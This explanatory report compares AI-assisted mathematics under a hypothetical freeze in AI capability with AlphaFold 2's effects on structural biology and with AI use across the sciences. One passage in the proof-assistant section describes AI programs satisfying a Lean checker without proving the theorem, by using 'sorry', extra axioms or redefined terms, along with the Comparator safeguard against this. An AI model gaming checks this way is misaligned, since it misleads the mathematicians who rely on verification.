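# AI-assisted mathematics at a fixed level of AI capability, compared with the empirical sciences

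## What it means to freeze AI capability, and how proofs and experiments are produced

AI-assisted mathematics is research in which computer programs find, write or check part of a mathematical argument. The main programs are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage, and which developers then train further to reason through problems. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Avigad recalls that mathematicians laughed at ChatGPT's answers to mathematical questions when it came out in November 2022. By October 2026, models were producing a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no help from a mathematician, according to *Mathematics of the Future* by Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), two members of MIT's mathematics department.

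If AI capability stopped improving at its December 2026 level, mathematicians would keep the tools they have and get no stronger ones. Would the way they do research keep changing, and by how much? The experience of biologists, chemists and physicists, who also work with AI, could help answer this, but it may mislead because a good prediction in biology still has to be tested by experiment, while a good proof does not.

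Etingof and Gerovitch briefly consider what would happen if AI progress had stopped on the day they wrote. They argue that even then nobody could practise mathematics in the old way, and that teaching, research and communication would all have to adapt. In a footnote, they add that the change will probably lag behind the technology because of high costs, restricted access and institutional inertia. All three obstacles can continue to ease for years after the models stop improving.

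In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, a blog post from September 2026, the mathematician Matt Baker writes that the new tools would be thrilling "if we could just freeze this moment in time". Students and untenured colleagues, he says, are frightened by the uncertainty about what comes next. He also expects mathematics to become more like a laboratory science wherever mathematicians manage AI systems, and more like a liberal art wherever they digest and explain what those systems find.

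There are also practical reasons to consider a fixed level of AI capability. Some people propose pausing or slowing AI development, and a pause that worked would leave mathematicians with roughly today's models for some time. Imagining that models stay the same also separates the effects of stronger models from those of mathematicians learning to use the models they have, which are hard to tell apart when models change every few months.

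### Three kinds of freeze

The answer depends a good deal on what stops.

In a *strict freeze*, neither the models nor their prices change. A mathematician in 2030 pays the same price for the same system as a mathematician today. Only the human side can still change, including skill, habits, journals and hiring.

In a *capability freeze*, the strongest models stop improving, but they get cheaper to run and more people gain access to them. Users also improve at *elicitation*, which means getting more out of the same model through better prompts and tools, repeated attempts and longer computing time.

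In a *public-model freeze*, only publicly available models stop improving. Developers keep improving their in-house models, and theorems from those models continue to appear in the literature for everyone else to learn.

The rest of this report assumes the capability freeze unless otherwise stated, because a real pause would most plausibly take that form. A rule against training stronger models would not stop engineers from making existing ones cheaper to run, or mathematicians from getting better at using them.

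The best recent estimate of how fast AI is getting cheaper comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, and on mathematics it fell 16- to 19-fold a year. Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one team's figures of 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a harder school competition.

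Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year when the level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. In a capability freeze no new levels appear, so the slower rate eventually applies to every level and matters more than the average. A proof attempt that costs $300 today would cost under $20 in a year at the rate for mathematics, and about $64 at the rate for a two-year-old level.

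Much of the measured fall in price, however, came from new models that matched an older model's score for less money. The price of reaching 75% on one science test dropped 725-fold in under 18 months because OpenAI replaced a model called o3 with a much cheaper one, GPT-5.6 Luna. A freeze that banned all new training, including the training of small, cheap models, would prevent such replacements and leave only better chips, better serving software and competition to lower prices. A reader commenting under the article also cautions that a benchmark price leaves out the cost of retries, checking and the person who signs off, and that the total cost probably falls much more slowly.

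### The baseline: December 2026

There is plenty of evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, but most of it is poor. Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the human help and the computing cost. The most reliable part of a baseline therefore comes from tests that set the problems in advance.

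First Proof (2026) is a non-profit project that sets AI systems research problems whose solutions exist but have never appeared in public. In October 2026, OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra, working alone, correctly solved seven of ten such problems for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls Astra and other models many times, solved nine for $1,888. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave a pre-release version of Astra one attempt, at up to $300, on each of 68 hard unsolved conjectures that interested the mathematician Paul Erdős. It settled two. Further attempts brought the total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also public, solved 15 open problems in three days in November, according to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026). So public models can settle some open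 questions cheaply, but they fail on most of the hard ones. In September, Baker's notebooks held dozens of problems that no public model could solve.

These models are also better at mathematics than at most other things. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch AI's capability index and 170 on its mathematics component, a record.

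Access to this level depends on a few companies. In First Proof's October test, the only system built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, solved none of the ten problems. Reviewers judged it generally weaker than the leading model of December 2025. If the companies raised prices or withdrew their models during a freeze, mathematicians would have no good substitute to run themselves.

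Some of the largest results came from models that outsiders cannot use. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and released work from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer count 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model tried, in *On mass-produced math* (2026). The model solved about 234 of the 372 in full (63%) and special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the problems it tried. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000.

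Not all of the most famous results were so cheap. Baker estimates that the computing behind OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, cost millions of dollars. Soon after, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude posted a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The news page AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* covered the event. OpenAI is working to release the model behind its October results. Under a capability freeze, that release would count as wider access to an existing system, not as an improvement.

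### How a language model attempts a proof

A language model writes text in small pieces, choosing each based on everything before it. Given a conjecture, a current model first writes out long working. It tries small cases, recalls theorems that look related, starts an argument, and drops it for another if it finds a gap. Then it writes up a proof. This process doesn't guarantee that any step is valid, and a false step can read as smoothly as a true one. Tao says that generative AI optimises for answers that appear satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at finding ones that appear satisfactory but aren't.

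Developers therefore wrap the model in a scaffold, which First Proof calls a harness. This is software that lets the model use tools, check its work and continue over many steps. Adamczewski and Bloom's test used a typical scaffold, which gave the model a command line, a text editor, Python, a computer algebra system, the proof assistant Lean and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The model could pass subtasks to other agents, keep notes and a to-do list, and check how much money and time it had left. It worked in a loop, writing a piece of the argument, running it, reading the error messages and revising, until Lean accepted a proof of the conjecture or of its negation, or until the attempt reached its limit of $300 or 72 hours. Its two successes in the main test took 15 and 16 hours.

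It is not very clear how much a scaffold adds to a fixed model, and much of what a capability freeze would leave open depends on this. ProofCouncil solved two more First Proof problems than Astra alone, at about fifty times the cost. But this comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because ProofCouncil also calls models from Anthropic and Google, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom cite a test on 492 conjectures about integer sequences in which an agent with subagents and a library of papers was no more accurate than one with only minimal tools. They included both anyway because they thought future models might make better use of them. Under a freeze there would be no future models, so users would have to work out how to make better use of these tools themselves.

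### What a proof assistant does

Avigad distinguishes between informal and formal proofs. A model can write an informal proof in the ordinary prose and symbols of a mathematics paper, which somebody then has to read. A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a program can check every step. Many systems switch between the two, taking ideas from the ordinary literature and testing them with the checker.

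The program that does the checking is a proof assistant, and the one most mathematicians use with AI is Lean. A complete theorem in Lean can be two lines long:

```lean
theorem odd_plus_odd (m n : Nat) : (2*m + 1) + (2*n + 1) = 2*(m + n + 1) := by
  omega
```

The first line states that for any natural numbers *m* and *n*, the sum of the odd numbers 2*m* + 1 and 2*n* + 1 is twice a whole number, and therefore even. The second line is the proof. It calls `omega`, a routine for whole-number arithmetic, which searches for a chain of elementary steps and passes it to Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. The kernel rejects an invalid chain whatever its source, so nobody has to trust `omega` or a language model that wrote something in its place. If the final 1 is changed to a 2, the statement becomes false and Lean reports an error.

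Research proofs take the same form but are far longer, and they draw on Mathlib, a shared library of formalised mathematics. A model may find a correct argument and then get stuck because the argument uses a standard theorem that nobody has yet added to Mathlib. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that their scores may substantially understate mathematical ability.

A program can also try to satisfy the checker without proving the intended theorem. It can use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, add an extra axiom, or redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom ran every submission through a second tool, Comparator, which compares the statement with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel.

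A proof checker cannot determine whether the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind. For the Erdős test, Bloom read the 18 statements that software had translated into Lean to make sure they meant what was intended. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the problems came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues noted that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a formal statement still takes far less reading than a referee normally has to do. One of the papers, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines.

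### From a solved problem to standard theory

A correct proof is an early stage in developing a mathematical result. Tao starts from the crudest goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and repeatedly asks what would go wrong if mathematicians pursued only that. This leads to five stages, and Tao remarks that only the first was ever an explicit goal of the community. A laboratory study also goes through stages, but they correspond only roughly to the mathematical ones.

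| A solved problem in mathematics | Nearest stage of a laboratory study |
|---|---|
| Before the first stage: someone poses the problem | Hypothesis |
| Generation: finding a complete argument | Design, experiment and analysis |
| Verification: establishing that it has no errors | Replication |
| Clear writing: an account other mathematicians can follow | Writing up, which any published study needs |
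| Acceptance: the community digests the result and values it | Use by other researchers |
| Entry into standard theory: textbooks and reference works | Use as settled knowledge |

Each of Tao's additions addresses a problem. If only solutions are rewarded, people will submit many wrong ones. Any mathematician with a public email address already receives purported proofs of famous conjectures. Even with verification, a long proof can pass every check without anyone understanding it. When Tao wrote, the website that collects Erdős's problems held dozens of AI-written submissions. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert had volunteered to vouch, and in several cases the submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

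The clarity of a proof is harder to judge. Tao finds that AI-written proofs dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the novel ones. Polishing can also remove the apologetic remarks and unusually careful lemmas that show readers of a human paper where the difficulty lies. In October, First Proof's referees also found exposition weak. A third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average scores for it.

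Acceptance depends on editors and referees who work largely without credit, and Tao argues that authors and their tools cannot speed it up alone. A result takes even longer to become part of standard theory. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one and connect it to its neighbours. Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process, and notes that language models learned from its products.

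Avigad describes a case in which the stages were far apart. In early 2024 a group of mostly junior mathematicians began working on a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. A company, Math Inc., finished it with its AI agent in early 2026, months after it had stopped communicating with the group. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so verifying it added almost nothing, and Avigad calls the formalisation "close to worthless" on its own. The group had wanted to understand the argument better and to build a library that later projects could use, and the AI-written code still needed revision for those purposes.

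Laboratory work has different delays. A biochemist who suspects that a molecule blocks an enzyme (hypothesis) chooses doses and controls (design), prepares the molecule and runs the test (experiment), and works out whether the effect can be distinguished from noise (analysis). Ideally, another laboratory repeats the work (replication) before anyone bases a drug programme on it (use). Replication takes about as much work as the first experiment and raises confidence only by degrees, whereas a Lean check takes little effort once the formal proof exists and settles whether that proof is valid.

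Tao's five stages start from a problem that has already been posed, so they leave out the top row of the table, choosing the question. That choice is a large part of research in both mathematics and the empirical sciences. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Neither their test nor First Proof's measures whether a model can discover such statements.

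## AlphaFold 2 in structural biology after 2021

Biologists have already experienced something close to a freeze in AI capability. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a free program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far more accurately than its predecessors. Its core ability then changed little for about three years. Structural biologists, who study these shapes, deposit nearly every published result in a public archive, so economists have been able to measure what they did with AlphaFold 2.

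### What the tool predicts and what an experiment costs

A protein is a chain of typically several hundred small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape helps determine what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding the order of the amino acids is cheap because it follows from the DNA, but finding the shape is expensive. A laboratory has to produce and purify the protein, then usually grow it into crystals and fire X-rays at them in a specialised facility. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to the economists Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Many attempts fail. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, note that fewer than 3% of the proteins chosen for the Protein Structure Initiative, a large programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, ended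 up with a structure in the archive.

Biologists therefore had structures for only a small and unrepresentative set of proteins. Of the about 570,000 biologically important proteins in SwissProt, the expert-curated list that Hill and Stein use, only 8% had an experimental structure when AlphaFold 2 arrived. At $100,000 each, solving the rest would have cost about $50 billion. Laboratories had favoured proteins that mattered for medicine, were easy to work with, or resembled a protein with a known structure, since a known structure makes it easier to solve a similar one.

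AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together across species, they probably lie close together in the folded protein. A neural network trained on experimental structures uses many such clues to predict the protein's complete shape, and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. In 2020, DeepMind entered the program in a blind test on structures that experimenters had solved but not yet released. Its accuracy score averaged nearly 90, and the assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy. Winning teams had rarely scored above 40 in the tests up to 2016, and the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018.

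### How much changed after the release

The database's first release covered 365,000 proteins, including almost all human ones. DeepMind added another 560,000 in December 2021, and by July 2022 the database held more than 200 million predictions, covering nearly every known protein. This kind of growth is possible under a capability freeze because it gave biologists wider access to an existing ability.

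In October 2021 DeepMind described AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts how several protein chains fit together. Among competing programs, RoseTTAFold reached comparable accuracy, while ESMFold was much faster but somewhat less accurate, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and can model proteins together with DNA, drug-like molecules and other partners, though DeepMind at first offered it only through a restricted, non-commercial server.

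AlphaFold 3 has little effect on the comparison, because Hill and Stein's data on experimental structures end in March 2024 and laboratories typically deposit a structure 11 months after collecting the data for it. The programs from 2021 and 2022 are a bigger problem, because nobody can cleanly separate their effects from those of AlphaFold 2. Hill and Stein's results are best understood as the effect of AlphaFold 2 and closely related programs.

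Within a year, DeepMind had run AlphaFold 2 on nearly every known protein, so biologists had a finished stock of answers and little more to extract from the program. Mathematicians with a frozen language model, by contrast, could keep giving it new problems and finding better ways to use it. The AlphaFold 2 case is therefore useful for estimating how long a field takes to absorb answers it already has, but much less useful for estimating how much more users can get out of an unchanged model.

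### Why laboratories kept running experiments

Laboratories did not cut back on experiments after AlphaFold 2 became available, even though a free prediction could be nearly as accurate as a $100,000 experiment. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and structures from the Covid-19 virus. The rate after July 2021 was the same as before or slightly higher. Papers reporting structures also continued to appear at a similar rate, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

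Near the end of the period, more than 60% of new structures came from data that researchers had collected after AlphaFold 2's release, so laboratories weren't simply finishing old projects. Researchers also didn't move in large numbers to proteins that the program predicts badly, since the average confidence score of the proteins they chose fell by only about one point.

One possible reason is that structural biologists kept doing the work they had trained for, whether or not it was still worthwhile. Hill and Stein take this seriously, but point out that leading journals kept publishing the results. A second reason is that predictions and experiments provide different information. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts a protein in its default state, whereas a biologist may need its shape when a particular drug is attached. The confidence scores aren't fully reliable either. Hill and Stein cite a comparison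 of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids with very high confidence scores were in the wrong place. Greener (2026), a structural bioinformatician, writes in the perspective *Where next for structural bioinformatics?* that structural biology is "in rude health" and that AlphaFold "only works some of the time".

Laboratories changed how they did the experiments much more than how many they did. About three-quarters of the structures come from X-ray crystallography, which records a pattern of scattered X-rays from which researchers must work out the protein's shape. The easiest way to do this is molecular replacement, which uses the known structure of a similar protein as a starting template. As a rule of thumb, the two proteins need to share at least 30% of their sequence. Before 2021, researchers usually had no good template if no related protein had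 a known structure. After that, they could use a predicted structure as the template.

Hill and Stein grouped structures by how closely each protein resembled its nearest solved relative. For proteins with no detectable solved relative, researchers used molecular replacement just under half the time before AlphaFold 2's release, and that share rose by 21 percentage points afterward. It rose by 12 points for proteins with a distant relative and by five to seven points for those with close relatives, where most researchers already used the method. By early 2024, when researchers used molecular replacement on a protein without a sufficiently similar relative and named their template, they had started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

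These were a minority of all experiments, because 87% of the structures in the data had a similar enough solved relative. That may help explain why a large change in method did not noticeably raise the field's output. Making the final step easier also does not help a laboratory that cannot grow a crystal.

### Research on newly predicted proteins

Many other biologists use structures without determining any themselves. Hill and Stein give the example of Andrea Pauli's laboratory, which studies fertilisation in zebrafish. Her team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. A predicted structure for another protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that three sperm proteins work together to recognise Bouncer. They tested the idea in experiments and published the result in *Cell* in 2024.

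To find out whether such cases were common, Hill and Stein needed to know what biologists would have studied without AlphaFold 2. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change when an event affects one much more than the other. AlphaFold 2's predictions added little to what was known about proteins that already had an experimental structure, but a great deal to what was known about those without one.

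| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins with an earlier structure | 1,000 | 600 | −40% |
| Proteins without one | 200 | 150 | −25% |

If papers on the second group had fallen at the same rate as papers on the first, there would have been 120 a year. There were 150, which is 25% more:

(150 ÷ 200) ÷ (600 ÷ 1,000) − 1 = 0.75 ÷ 0.60 − 1 = 0.25

With this method, the estimated effect of AlphaFold 2 is a 25% relative gain, even though the second group had fewer papers than before. Comparing rates matters because the groups differ so much in size. The first group lost 400 papers, but the second had only 200 to lose. In the real data, proteins with a structure had on average 9 to 18 times as many papers as those without one, depending on how the papers are counted.

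Hill and Stein applied this comparison to 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers written to report a structure. They found a relative gain of 16% when they counted a paper once for every protein it covered, 22% when they divided each paper among its proteins, and 25% when they used only papers about a single protein. By 2024 the gain had reached 35 to 40%.

As in the example, these are relative gains. The average yearly number of papers in the data was lower from 2022 onwards than before, by about 39% for proteins with an earlier structure and 29% for those without. Part of that fall is probably because SwissProt's curators take time to add recent papers. The figures therefore show that attention shifted towards the newly predicted proteins, but not that biologists published more overall.

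The comparison assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AlphaFold 2. Nobody can observe that, but they did move roughly in parallel from 2017 to 2020. The size of the effect is less certain, because the gain dropped to between 7 and 17% when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a fairly distant relative had a structure.

Papers about previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about solved proteins did, as one would expect if the predictions had caused the shift. But even in 2024, only about 2% of all the papers cited the AlphaFold papers, which seems low if the predictions caused a shift of 35 to 40%. Hill and Stein suggest that many biologists use the predictions without citing them. If that is wrong, something else must account for part of the shift.

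### How users can gain while the total stays flat

A report from the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, seems at first to contradict the finding that experimental output stayed flat. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) compared researchers whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold 2 users submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher, and their structures tended to be less similar to known ones. Google DeepMind (2025) described this as an increase of over 40% in "novel experimental protein structures", but the 45 to 49% covers all the structures that users submitted, and the report measures novelty separately.

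Google DeepMind supported the work and some of its staff commented on it, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. DeepMind's involvement is a reason for some caution, but the difficulty of comparing AlphaFold 2 users with non-users is a stronger one.

Suppose a field has 100 laboratories that each produce ten structures a year, for a total of 1,000. Then 25 of them adopt a new tool and increase their output to 13 each, while the other 75 fall to nine. Users now produce 44% more than non-users, but the total is still 1,000 (25 × 13 + 75 × 9). This could happen if users won a larger share of limited grants, staff or time at X-ray facilities. It could also happen if the tool had no effect and the laboratories that adopted it were already about to grow. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records to reduce this second possibility,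 but acknowledge that they could not eliminate it.

Users may also have raised total output by too little to notice. If a fifth of the field became 45% more productive and everyone else's productivity stayed the same, total output would rise by 9%, which could be hard to see in fluctuating quarterly counts.

Counting structures can also exaggerate the gain, because a laboratory can solve one protein many times with different molecules attached and deposit each result separately. In the Innovation Growth Lab's data, individual users published only 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5.1% more, a marginally significant result. The users may have put more structures into each paper or chosen harder problems that took longer to write up.

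There is some evidence that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 take on harder problems. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) examined 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank. Structures from papers that cite AlphaFold 2 fit their experimental data less well than others do, but the X-ray data behind them were also less precise. Among structures with equally precise data, the difference disappeared. The users seem to have worked just as carefully as other researchers, but on more difficult proteins.

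Sun and colleagues also asked whether the field as a whole had shifted toward novel structures. They called a structure novel if nobody had previously solved one from the same family of closely related protein sequences, allowing a year for projects already under way. Before AlphaFold 2, the share of novel structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. That estimate assumes the decline would have continued in a straight line for more than three years, when it might have slowed anyway. But the change appeared mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, and they found no clear change among papers that don't cite AlphaFold.

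This last comparison is weaker than it looks. Researchers who pick a protein with no solved relative have the most reason to use a prediction, and so to cite AlphaFold. Papers that cite AlphaFold would therefore contain more novel proteins even if the tool had not influenced anyone's choice of protein.

Mohnen and Gans reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive. They compared proteins for which AlphaFold 2 usably predicts most of the chain with proteins for which it doesn't. For fully predicted proteins, the number of experimental structures rose by 41% and follow-up work on already solved proteins by 64%, relative to proteins without usable predictions. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise, and the proteins that researchers did solve for the first time tended to be closer to known ones. Researchers produced more structures of known proteins in new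 shapes or with other molecules attached, and fewer structures of proteins from new families.

Sun and colleagues follow the mix of projects over time, while Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, so other changes in the field could bias the two results in different ways. It is still unclear whether AlphaFold 2 led experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins or away from them. The evidence that other biologists broadened their work is stronger. Sun and colleagues, using a different collection of papers from Hill and Stein's, found that research relying on structures had also turned towards genes whose proteins had no experimental structure. By 2025 these genes' share of that research was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend.

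### How soon each effect came

Crystallographers changed their methods almost immediately after the July 2021 release of AlphaFold 2. The gap in template use between proteins with and without a solved relative had been about 40 percentage points. It began to close after the release and was under ten points by early 2024. The change was easy because crystallographers' software already accepted a known structure as a template, and they could use a prediction instead.

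Adoption then levelled off. Sun and colleagues found that the share of new structures from papers citing AlphaFold 2 followed an S-shaped curve, and a curve fitted only to data up to late 2022 predicted the later plateau. By 2024 the share was about 20% for X-ray structures and 39% for structures from cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers freeze proteins and photograph them with an electron microscope. More time with the same tool did not lead every laboratory to use it, or at least to cite it.

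The effects on other research took longer to appear. Papers on what proteins do were the first to shift towards newly predicted proteins, but only by about 16%. Papers on disease, on how cells produce proteins and on how proteins interact began to shift around 2023, and by 2024 their relative gains were between 60 and 100%. The gains kept growing for years after the predictions became available because biologists had to notice a prediction, form an idea, test it in the laboratory and publish the result. Better predictions contributed little or nothing to this growth.

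Early drug research has not shown a comparable shift. Hill and Stein counted tests of whether small molecules attach to particular proteins in ChEMBL, a public database. They found a relative rise of about 2% for previously unsolved proteins, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of roughly 22% to a rise of roughly 34%, so an effect as large as the one on basic research could have gone undetected. The database also omits tests that companies never publish.

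If drug researchers really haven't moved, it is most likely because a protein's structure alone gives them too little reason to start working on it. They first need evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Toxicity tests and clinical trials come later. Hill argues in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any one task would not meaningfully speed it up.

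Even a successful drug project would take much longer than the period these studies cover. Researchers first reported the structure of HIV protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce, in 1989, and American regulators approved the first drug against it in 1995. Those six years were exceptionally fast because the AIDS epidemic was urgent. Drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years, so a drug from a project that began with one of the first predictions in July 2021 would normally reach patients between 2031 and 2036.

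## AI across the natural sciences: publication records and automated laboratories

AlphaFold 2 is one tool in one well-documented field, and AI may have affected other sciences differently. Several teams have therefore compared the publication records of scientists who use AI with those of scientists who don't. These records cover far more people than a study of one tool can, but they make it harder to tell what AI caused. They also span several generations of AI, so they can't directly show what would happen if AI capability stayed fixed.

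### Scientists who use AI publish more

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Their study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, appeared in updated form in *Nature* in 2026. They left out mathematics and computer science because most papers that develop AI methods appear in those fields, and they wanted to study scientists who use AI rather than those who invent it. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about mathematicians.

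The researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Its first examples came from eight journals and conferences devoted to AI, and a second round of training added other venues where the model had found mostly AI papers. Twelve experts then labelled a sample of 1,320 papers. Three experts read each paper, and they nearly always agreed. Against their labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a scale that penalises both missed papers and false alarms.

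The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. It would have missed papers whose authors used AI without mentioning it. The flagged papers relied mostly on older techniques that find patterns in data, so the study's findings apply more to specialised tools than to chatbots.

| Measure | AI users or AI papers, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 3.02 times as many |
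| Citations per scientist per year | 4.84 times as many |
| Citations per paper per year | 98.7% more |
| Expected time before first leading a project | 7.33 years instead of 8.70 |
| Size of research team | 1.33 fewer people (19%) |
| Range of topics | 4.63% narrower |
| Follow-on engagement | 22% lower |

These are correlations, and selection could explain a good deal of them. Scientists who adopt AI may already have had more money, data or ambition. If a scientist counts as a user after a single AI paper, those who publish more are also more likely to be counted as users. Suppose that half of all scientists publish 10 papers and half publish 40, that each paper has a 1% chance of using AI, and that AI has no effect on output. About 10% of the first group and 33% of the second will become users. Users will then have published 33 papers on average and non-users 23, a gap of 46%. Real publication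 records are more unequal than this, so the gap could be larger.

Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found that AI users published more and received more citations. They conclude that AI itself contributes to the difference, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. The career figures are especially easy to misread because someone who leaves research after two papers has had little chance to use AI. Early leavers will therefore mostly count as non-users, and users will seem to have more successful careers.

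Teams using AI were smaller mainly because they had fewer junior members. Teams without AI averaged 2.89 scientists who had never led a project, compared with 1.99 on teams with AI. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, with averages of 4.01 and 3.58. If AI really lets senior researchers manage with fewer juniors, some of the gain in output comes with a loss of training for new scientists.

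### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and calculating how widely batches of papers were spread. AI papers were less spread out than other papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI use was heaviest in areas with plenty of data, which is the best explanation they found for the narrower range.

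Follow-on engagement, or how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other, was lower when the earlier work used AI. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers take up the same popular problem without building on one another's work.

They write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but the 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't measure a change in science as a whole. AI papers could be concentrated in a few areas while other research covered the same range of topics as before. Some of the clustering may also come from shared methods, because two papers that use neural networks will have words and references in common even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours.

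A second large study supports the narrower claim that AI papers cluster. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) examined 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 and separated those that used AI as a research method from those that only mentioned it. The works that used AI were concentrated in fewer topics and drew heavily on computer science and conventional statistics.

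Generative AI doesn't seem to have had the same effect so far. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the variety of topics hardly changed after ChatGPT appeared. In biology and medicine, it seemed to fall sharply, but most of the fall disappeared when they filtered out standard phrases about licensing, open-source disclosures and contributors' roles.

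Zheng, Hong and colleagues followed 775,323 biomedical scientists in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) and found that 35.5% published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4% in 2022. Scientists whose papers showed the most AI-assisted writing entered new fields more often, but they had also done so before 2023.

The difference may arise because programs that find patterns in data need large datasets, which draws scientists to subjects that have them. A chatbot that explains an unfamiliar literature or writes code is useful in almost any subject, so there is less reason to expect it to draw scientists to the same problems.

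### Generative AI in scientific papers

Scientists quickly took up language models for writing. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated their use from words that the models overuse. In December 2025, for example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with the 33% expected from the trend before ChatGPT. Combining many such words across 1.2 million papers, they estimated that language models had helped write or edit 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% that December. Use was about twice as common in passages discussing results as in passages describing methods.

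In astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) estimates the share of such papers at 54% for 2025. The estimate ranges from 36% to about 80% under other assumptions about how human writing would have changed. Only 0.81% of that year's papers disclosed any use. The only figures for physics are older. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites estimates from September 2024 that place physics between computer science, at up to 22%, and mathematics, at about 9%. Different methods can give very different results for the same field and year, so these numbers are a poor guide to which field uses language models most.

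Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. After scientists first posted an abstract that looked AI-assisted, their output rose relative to that of similar scientists, by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 53% on bioRxiv (biology). Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions gained the most, up to 89%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from easier writing in English rather than from faster research.

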